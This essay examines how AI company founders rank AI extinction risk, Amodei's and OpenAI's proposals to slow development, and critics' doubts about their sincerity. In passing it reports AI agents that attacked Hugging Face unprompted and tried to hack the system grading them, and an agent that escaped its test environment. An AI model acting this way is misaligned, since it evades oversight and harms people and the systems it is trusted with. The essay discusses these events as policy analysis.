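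Masrani objects in *Against longtermism* that people can use this reasoning to defund any charity by adjusting the numbers. If 10²⁴ lives are at stake, a project with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of preventing extinction is worth 10,000 lives, and no experiment could show that the chance is lower. Counting only people alive today limits this. With 8 billion lives at stake, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving everyone is worth less than a hundredth of a life. An advocate can still exaggerate the risk or the effect of the work, but can no longer make up for a negligible chance of success by imagining a larger future.

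The objection is also weaker when the danger has a probability of several percent. If AI has a 3 percent chance of killing everyone and a national programme removes a tenth of that risk, the programme has about a 1 in 330 chance of preventing the catastrophe. People routinely act on much smaller chances, such as when they wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death.

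But a high risk of catastrophe does not mean that any one person's contribution is likely to matter. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers it by about one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill concede that few everyday decisions depend on odds like that. With a 3 percent risk instead of their 0.1 percent, the donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe rises to only about one in 330 million. Someone who refuses to act on such odds might support a government programme but give their own money to bednets.

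### What changes when only present lives count

Some projects make sense only for the sake of later generations. A refuge where a few thousand people could survive and rebuild, for example, would save almost nobody alive today. Shulman and Thornley think governments should pay for refuges only to the extent that citizens want to help future people. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think could pay for extensive refuges. They expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to justify funding most of the other work longtermists want, since the most effective measures against extinction also protect people alive now.

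Ignoring future generations also weakens the case for delaying AI. A longtermist would accept a year's delay for even a tiny cut in extinction risk, because a year is a small part of a very long future. Bostrom's case for short delays counts only people alive today. He has said he would not argue that this is the correct view, though it might form part of a more complex one.

The ranking of risks also depends on whether future lives count. To a longtermist, extinction is vastly worse than a disaster that kills half of humanity, because the survivors of the disaster could rebuild and have descendants. If only present lives count, extinction is twice as bad. Many people already think this way. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people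 to consider the long-term consequences.

This matters most for nuclear war, since Ord considers a full-scale war 50 times as likely as one that causes an existential catastrophe. The table compares AI with the other risks by chance of extinction and by expected deaths. It assumes that Ord's existential catastrophe from AI kills everyone, and that full-scale nuclear wars and other catastrophes short of extinction kill half of humanity.

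| Source of the estimates | AI compared with nuclear war: extinction | AI compared with nuclear war: expected deaths | AI compared with engineered pandemics: extinction | AI compared with engineered pandemics: expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 100 times | 4 times | 3 times | No separate figure |
| Tournament experts | 5 times | 1.8 times | 3 times | 3.8 times |
| Superforecasters | 5 times | 0.6 times | 38 times | 3 times |

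AI's lead over nuclear war falls from a factor of 100 to a factor of 4 on Ord's estimates and disappears on the superforecasters' estimates. If the lesser catastrophes killed a quarter of humanity instead of half, the superforecasters would still expect more deaths from nuclear war than from AI, while the experts would expect about twice as many from AI as from nuclear war.

Both groups still put the risk from AI at three to four times the risk from engineered pandemics. That ratio is down steeply from 38 for the superforecasters but up slightly for the experts, because the experts also think AI is much more likely than a pathogen to cause a catastrophe short of extinction. Including natural pandemics would lower the ratio for both groups.

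## Why do founders of AI companies hold this view?

Several founders of today's leading AI companies called AI the greatest threat to humanity before they had much to sell. In 2011, a year after co-founding the London laboratory DeepMind, Shane Legg told a contributor to the forum LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century. He put an engineered pathogen a close second, but added that he knew little about pathogens. When asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity soon after reaching human level, he answered maybe 5 percent, maybe 50 percent, and doubted that anyone had a good estimate.

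In August 2014 Elon Musk, who then ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably our biggest existential threat. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* records that he later gave $10 million for research on the risk.

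In February 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He thought some other dangers were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills, but he doubted that a virus would kill everyone. He was therefore ranking dangers by the threat of extinction rather than by how likely they were to happen. The superforecasters later made the same distinction when comparing AI with nuclear war.

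In the second part, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts*, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology and proposed, among other things, that software should need a person's approval before each new round of improving itself. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reports that Altman, in Obama's place, would have committed perhaps $100 billion to AI safety. That is more than 50 times what charitable funders expect to give in 2026.

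### From ranking to urgency

Once they were running large AI companies, the founders more often called AI urgent than ranked it first among risks. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, about two years after its founders left OpenAI, makes a case for urgency that does not depend on comparing AI with pandemics or nuclear war. The founders thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave well reliably. They did not know how hard that problem was, so they planned for several cases. If it proved insoluble, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and warn others.

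In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, told the *Guardian* that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. He mainly argued that governments had taken too long to coordinate on climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI.

Dario Amodei, co-founder and CEO of Anthropic, came closest to reviving the old ranking. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) compared future AI to a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thought a competent official might call it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century", a period that includes the invention of nuclear weapons. But he was describing a world in which such AI already existed, not the models of January 2026.

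| Founder | Date | Comparison with other risks | Did he put AI first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | Top risk of the century, with engineered pathogens close behind | Yes |
| Musk | 2014 | Probably the biggest existential threat | Yes, as a guess |
| Altman | 2015 | Greatest threat to humanity's existence, though a virus was more certain | Yes, for extinction |
| Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | May 2023 | "Alongside" pandemics and nuclear war | No |
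| Hassabis | October 2023 | As serious as climate change | No |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Perhaps the worst security threat in a century | Yes, once very powerful AI exists |

UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* accuses Amodei of also ranking AI above environmental harm, citing his complaint about "tired old hot-button issues". In his essay, Amodei uses that phrase for whatever distracts US policymakers from AI, and the sentence does not mention the environment.

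### Amodei's argument, step by step

Amodei has published the fullest version of the present case, in four essays during 2026. Taken together, they make roughly this argument:

1. AI that outperforms the best human experts at most intellectual work could arrive within a few years.
2. Such AI could turn against people, or help someone do enormous harm.
3. The size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how governments regulate it.
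4. AI is now improving faster than the safeguards.
5. Companies should therefore slow down, but not stop.

The AI that worries Amodei would work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January he wrote that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further off. His main evidence was that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. Mowshowitz is more worried about AI than Amodei, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he gave this level of AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Several forecasters have since moved much closer to Amodei's early date.

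Amodei thinks AI could turn against people, but he doesn't think it must. He rejects the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, because he thinks it assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, while real models are more complicated. Still, he expects some of their strange behaviour to be persistent and some to be destructive. He thinks that is enough to create an existential danger in a system that is intelligent, able to act and hard to control. He also doubts that rival AIs would keep one another in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the models may all fail together.

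Some of the people he was answering think he misdescribed their argument. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who replied that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would be as dangerous as one with a single goal. Power helps with almost any goal, so more complicated goals give little protection. If Yudkowsky is right, companies would have to get an AI's goals almost exactly right, and ordinary careful work might not be enough.

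Amodei's strategy depends on careful work being enough to keep the risks of AI low. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of disaster depend on developers' choices and aren't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Whether a terrorist can misuse a model depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how its developers train it, how well they can inspect it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he thinks, the risks can be "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei's examples show that bad choices would raise the risk, but not how low good choices could bring it, especially for systems much more capable than any that researchers have tested.

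### What changed Amodei's mind

In January, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought it could be slowed only slightly, and wrote that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Harlan Stewart, whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, objected that this reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to act as though the problem might be nearly impossible to solve until it had enough evidence otherwise.

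By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. One of the two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He thought this progress, if unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. METR's measurements, published two months later, supported his claim about the speed, although they were made at Anthropic, his own company.

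His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei noted that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with equally bad goals could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage on that scale would count as a catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI specialists, but it is far short of extinction. Amodei expected the possible damage to grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

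Amodei's change of mind fits the condition he set in January, since an actual attack is stronger evidence than a thought experiment. It also fits his view that a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. Ord used nearsightedness as a reason to postpone specific research, while Amodei uses it as a reason to postpone the next generation of AI until researchers have learned from this one.

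Amodei is also in a hurry because legislatures are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that four years earlier AI could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that it now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

### A 14-day wait and a six-week delay

Amodei's September plan began with giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, a step Anthropic adopted on its own. He then wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments to seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones. In the November essay, he proposed a US law that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and announced two steps Anthropic would take without waiting for the law.

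The first was a waiting period. Whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research that would make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic calls the shorter wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

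The wait slows research only a little while people still do much of the work. Suppose each new model makes researchers 1.5 times as productive as the last one did. If they keep the old model for another 14 days, they lose about five days of work at the new pace, and with a 90-day wait, they lose 30. The rule matters more if AI begins to build its successors very quickly. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would limit Anthropic to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. Twenty-six generations a year would still be extraordinarily fast, so the shorter wait would prevent only the most extreme runaway loops.

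Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He stressed that no incident had prompted the delay and promised to extend it if the work was not good enough by January. The Straits Times reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems, though the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

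Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But McAleese guesses that each extra year of research lowers the risk by one percentage point, and at that rate delaying superintelligence by six weeks would lower it by only about 0.1 points. If Anthropic waits and its rivals do not, superintelligence may arrive just as soon, and the main benefit is that Anthropic's own model is safer and harder to steal.

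### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day, 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible. They treat this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people.

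They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also propose that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future.

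In one respect, this goes further than Amodei's argument for taking time to align AI and make it secure. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A company that had solved alignment would therefore still have to stop at the ceiling until people could follow what its AI was doing. The test for the first threshold would be whether developers can reliably monitor their models.

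The proposal leaves the hardest decisions open: where to set the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it and what would happen to one that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of setting no limits. OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. But o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o despite having roughly the same pretraining loss, so a limit on perplexity alone would have applied equally to both.

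OpenAI's founders made more specific proposals three years earlier, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a cap on how much AI capability could grow each year. They also wanted an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, with the power to audit companies and restrict what they deploy. Altman was still seeking government action in September 2026, when he asked the UN Security Council for shared standards. That month, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its isolated test environment.

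EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that both authors think handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but disagree about the risks and the safeguards.

### Why they build what they fear

The founders' oldest reason for building AI despite its dangers is that someone else would build it anyway. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if "someone other than Google" got there first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI that December, as its co-chairs. Musk explained in an interview that they wanted AI to be widespread. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* quotes the interview and replies with a parable in which scientists prevent any country from monopolising nuclear weapons by sending every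 household instructions for building one.

OpenAI expanded the argument in 2023. It said that superintelligence was getting cheaper to build every year, more groups were trying and the rewards were enormous, so preventing it might take a worldwide surveillance regime, which could still fail. Amodei adds that authoritarian governments must not build it first.

The founders also think a careful company can do good that a critic outside the industry cannot. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some safety research needs the most capable models, so a group serious about safety needs to have them. Amodei's larger hope is a "Race to the Top", in which a company that succeeds commercially while behaving responsibly puts pressure on its rivals to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they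 turned down. He finds that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

Another reason is the benefits AI could bring. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so he thinks delay would also lead to deaths. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

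### Does a careful company make the race safer?

Critics object most strongly to the decision to build. The claim that others would build AI anyway is partly self-fulfilling, because each new company gave the next founder another reason to believe it. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI as an alternative to Google, people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after breaking with OpenAI. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, which planned to avoid commercial pressure by releasing no products until it had a safe superintelligence.

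The argument is still reasonable for a small company joining a crowded field, because the field would carry on without it. It becomes weaker as the company gets ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is now winning the race. When the leader slows down, the frontier moves more slowly until another company takes the lead. Anthropic could not have slowed the frontier this way in 2021.

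Suppose five companies are developing very powerful AI, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful founder is deciding whether to start another, which would have a 2 percent chance.

| What happens | Chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The founder stays out | 22.6% |
| The founder joins and the others do not change | 24.2% |
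| The founder's company replaces one of the five | 20.2% |
| The founder joins and the others copy its methods, falling to 4% each | 20.1% |
| The founder joins and the others hurry to keep up, rising to 6% each | 28.1% |

Even a careful extra company adds some risk, so joining is justified only if the company displaces a worse one or makes the others safer. In this example, total risk would stay the same if each of the other companies' risk fell from 5 percent to about 4.6 percent, so a modest good influence would be enough. But an equally modest push towards haste would make joining a mistake. If all the companies' methods are likely to fail for the same reason, as Amodei fears, an extra company adds less risk, but careful practices that rely on those methods also protect less.

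Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has had a good influence. Other companies have adopted parts of its method of training models on written principles. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But Amodei chose these examples himself, and nobody has measured how much Anthropic's success has made its rivals hurry. He acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place, so the case for leading is weaker than the case for taking part.

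Anthropic exists to show that a company can be careful and still compete. The waiting period is a small test of that theory, and the result is not encouraging, because Anthropic adopted only a sixth to a quarter of the wait that its chief executive, Amodei, recommends. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. That supports Amodei's call for legislation, since a rule that bound every company would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting. It also suggests that setting an example will not be enough.

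Stopping may also be less hopeless than the founders believe. Critics who want a ban on smarter-than-human AI point out that governments have agreed to limits on nuclear weapons and on the genetic engineering of people. OpenAI's 2023 proposal relied on tracking chips and electricity use to enforce a limit on the speed of AI development, and an agency that could do that could probably enforce a much stricter limit. The founders' best reply is that costs keep falling, so a ban would become harder to enforce every year.

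Competition with China raises a similar difficulty. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can use export controls to slow China down. A larger lead weakens the claim that a longer pause would hand superintelligence to an authoritarian state.

The benefits of AI are a reason to build it eventually, but they favour building it soon only if the lives lost to delay outweigh the risk that delay would remove. Bostrom and McAleese reached different conclusions on that comparison. Amodei thinks another year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the danger, so by his own account a considerable delay could be justified.

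### The founders who disagree

Other founders reject the fear itself. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French company Mistral, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence was really about creating God, and that he was an atheist. Yann LeCun makes the most detailed technical case against the fear. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs. He calls AI doom far less likely than nuclear holocaust, roughly the opposite of Altman's 2015 ranking.

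LeCun's first reason is that he does not think large language models can lead to superintelligence. They produce text one small piece at a time, and in his account each piece carries some chance e of taking the answer off course. If errors are independent and the model can never recover from one, the chance that an answer of n pieces stays correct is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If an AI has a 1 percent chance of error on each piece of an answer, an answer of 100 pieces has about a 37 percent chance of being right, and one of 500 pieces has less than 1 percent. An AI like that could not carry out any long plan, including one to seize power. But this calculation assumes that errors are permanent, and current models can notice their mistakes and go back to fix them. OpenAI's agents kept up a coordinated attack for several days, which would have been almost impossible if their errors had compounded in this way.

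LeCun also argues that language models don't understand the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of data through the eyes, roughly as much as the largest language models get from all their training text. A child learns from that experience what happens when a cup falls off a table, and can then plan by imagining the results of an action. LeCun has joked that we should find some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before we worry about controlling one smarter than ourselves. His argument about the physical world is a stronger objection than the formula, particularly for robots and laboratory work, but it is less reassuring about an AI that does its damage through computers.

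LeCun would not expect even a very intelligent machine to want power. He argues that people's desire to dominate others comes from their evolution as a social species, not from intelligence. Yudkowsky's reply to Amodei applies here too. An AI with no urge to dominate could still seek power because power would help it do something else.

LeCun's answer is to redesign AI so that it predicts the consequences of its actions and can choose only those that satisfy both its task and a set of fixed guardrails. He expects engineers to improve these guardrails gradually, as they made jet engines reliable over decades without first proving that they could be safe. That method depends on surviving the early failures. The attack on Hugging Face was one such failure, which people stopped and learned from, but Amodei fears that a later one will be too large to stop.

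If AMI Labs succeeds, LeCun will have built the kind of system that he thinks language models can never become. He could then no longer cite the weaknesses of language models as a reason not to worry, and his case would depend on whether engineers can write guardrails that match their intentions and that a very capable AI cannot get around.

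## Should the founders' warnings count as evidence?

Altman, Amodei, LeCun and Mensch all founded companies that build AI, but only Altman and Amodei fear it could end humanity, so knowing how to build AI evidently does not settle the matter. A founder's warning is still testimony from someone who sees unreleased models and internal data, but who may also profit from being believed.

How much a founder's warning should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the founder would be to give it if there were no danger. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a founder would warn the public 90 percent of the time if AI were going to cause a catastrophe and 60 percent of the time if it were not. A reader who had put the risk at 3 percent should then raise it to about 4.4 percent. If the founder would warn only 10 percent of the time when no catastrophe was coming, the reader should raise it to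 about 22 percent. Founders might give false warnings to sell something or because they are honestly mistaken, and proof that they are sincere would rule out only the first reason.

### Danger as advertising

Some critics think founders talk about danger to advertise the power of their AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, rejects this suspicion. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) summarizes the critics' view as the idea that AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for office work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has said that Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety".

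Amodei's record does not fit the claim that the warnings were only marketing. If they were, they should have begun when the companies had products, and people with nothing to sell should worry less. In October 2013 he took part in a long recorded debate about the risk from superintelligence, when, Alexander reports, he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired a policy adviser who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avert a catastrophic race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei's September 2026 plan for companies to slow down together is recognisably the same idea as the coalition.

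The other founders' records are less clear. Legg named AI as his top risk a year after co-founding DeepMind, though the company had little to sell at the time. Altman published his warning only ten months before launching OpenAI, and he may already have been thinking about starting it.

Researchers outside the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10 percent or more. LeCun and Mensch sell AI while dismissing the danger, so a company does not need to frighten people to attract customers.

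A sincere, long-held belief can still be useful for marketing. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes a week in September when OpenAI both promoted its models and warned about the pace of AI development. On Thursday it released GPT-6 Astra. On Sunday its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On Tuesday OpenAI announced that an even stronger model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The timing might have been chosen for marketing, but a worried scientist would also speak up just when a much stronger model arrived.

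### Rules that favour the companies already ahead

Another suspicion is that the leading companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, a form of regulatory capture. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics saw this motive in OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls for regulation in September. Mistral told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk. Mistral has its own interest here, since strict rules might stop it from continuing to publish its models' weights.

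A company trying to shut out rivals would probably ask for expensive licences and demanding inspections. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, and it includes very little of either. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the government or the evaluators. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's, and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

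Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). That standard might work for a model that gives out instructions for a known weapon, but it would be much harder to show that an unprecedented loss of control was imminent before it had begun.

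The draft therefore suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from the government more than from competitors. This fits a different suspicion, that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, which Curi and colleagues quote from the New York legislator Alex Bores. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped AI and automated AI research.

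Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language, but left out some things the company would like to see in law. He said some of Amodei's ideas about slowing down were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy, and that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and would change. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would settle for.

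Either motive is a reason to examine the rules a company proposes, but neither shows that AI is safe. A large drug company may gain when regulators require strict trials that small rivals cannot afford, but untested drugs can still kill people.

### Warnings before a share sale

Amodei's first essay on slowing down appeared about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. In September, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings. *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) suggests the warnings may help with the coming listings and with political goals before the US midterm elections. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly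 bad outcomes)*, also finds the timing suspicious, though he accepts that many founders held these fears long before.

If the share sale explained the warnings, they should have grown louder before it and faded afterwards. They did grow louder, but the attack on Hugging Face and the acceleration that METR later measured came in the same months and could also explain the change. The warnings did not fade after the sale. Amodei published his second essay and announced the delay in pretraining 11 days after the listing, when Anthropic already had the investors' money. But he and his staff presumably still owned many shares, so they still had an interest in the price.

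Anthropic also put the danger in its prospectus, the legal document that describes a company to possible investors. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, reports that "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" came first in its list of risks. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk, so lawyers list almost everything.

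A better test of sincerity is whether the founders do things that cost them money. The six-week delay looks costly, and so does letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose about 16 percent to $106.45, their highest closing price so far, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). That added roughly $200 billion or more to the company's value. If investors had expected the delay to cost Anthropic much, the announcement should have lowered the share price.

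Caution may indeed attract investors, or investors may have thought the delay too small to matter. The rise may also have had nothing to do with the essay, because the shares had fallen to $73.85 the week before and had already gained more than 10 percent in the previous trading session. One day's price is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but it makes it hard to present the delay as a great sacrifice.

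### The charge that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company"

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement on extinction risk from AI, which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, signed. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the same organisation launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urges the public to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

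*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the center's three charges. Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage. In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back a model, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally. It also lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The change of policy matters most for judging whether Anthropic means what it says. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do would hurt a company most when the pause became necessary, so keeping it would have been strong evidence of sincerity. Dropping it shows that Anthropic was less willing to accept that harm than it had said. The leaked draft gives some support to the charge about lobbying, although making a weak proposal differs from working to weaken someone else's bill.

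The signers disagree about AI. They include Nate Soares, who leads one of the oldest AI safety groups, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some have competing interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. They could all object to Anthropic's power without agreeing that AI might kill everyone, so the number of signers is not evidence for or against that danger.

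The statement is also a poor reason to dismiss Amodei's fears. Racing to build self-improving AI is reckless only if such AI is dangerous, as Amodei says. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He was accusing the company of self-deception, which implies that its founders believe what they say.

### Do the measures match the warnings?

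Other critics looked at how long Anthropic's measures would delay a disaster. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, written after the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85. He assumed that self-improving AI would need six more generations to escape control and that all progress would stop during each 14-day wait. On those assumptions, Anthropic's rule would delay the disaster by 84 days.

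Even that figure is probably too high, because researchers would keep working with the previous model while they waited. The AI Futures Project ran the measures through its forecasting model, and Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

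The AI Futures Project welcomes the measures but considers them far too small. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

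Amodei answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", for the same reasons he builds AI. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he calls the 14-day wait a small first step.

Alexander defends staying in the race in more detail in *Against SURA* (2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the policy Häggström favours. Suppose a global pause proves impossible and a worried company is six months ahead of a careless one. If the worried company stops today, the careless one catches up and carries on. If it keeps going until the last safe moment, it can spend those six months studying alignment on the most advanced AI available. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

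Alexander explains how someone could sincerely fear AI and still build it. But an insincere founder would behave the same way, so continuing to build AI is weak evidence for or against sincerity. The two would act differently once they had to use their lead for safety, but by then it would be too late for outsiders to act on what they learned. For now, a more useful test is whether a company supports binding rules that would slow it and its competitors equally. Amodei asks for such rules in his essays, but the draft bill his company gave to lawmakers did not include his speed limit.

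### Researchers who left and one who stayed

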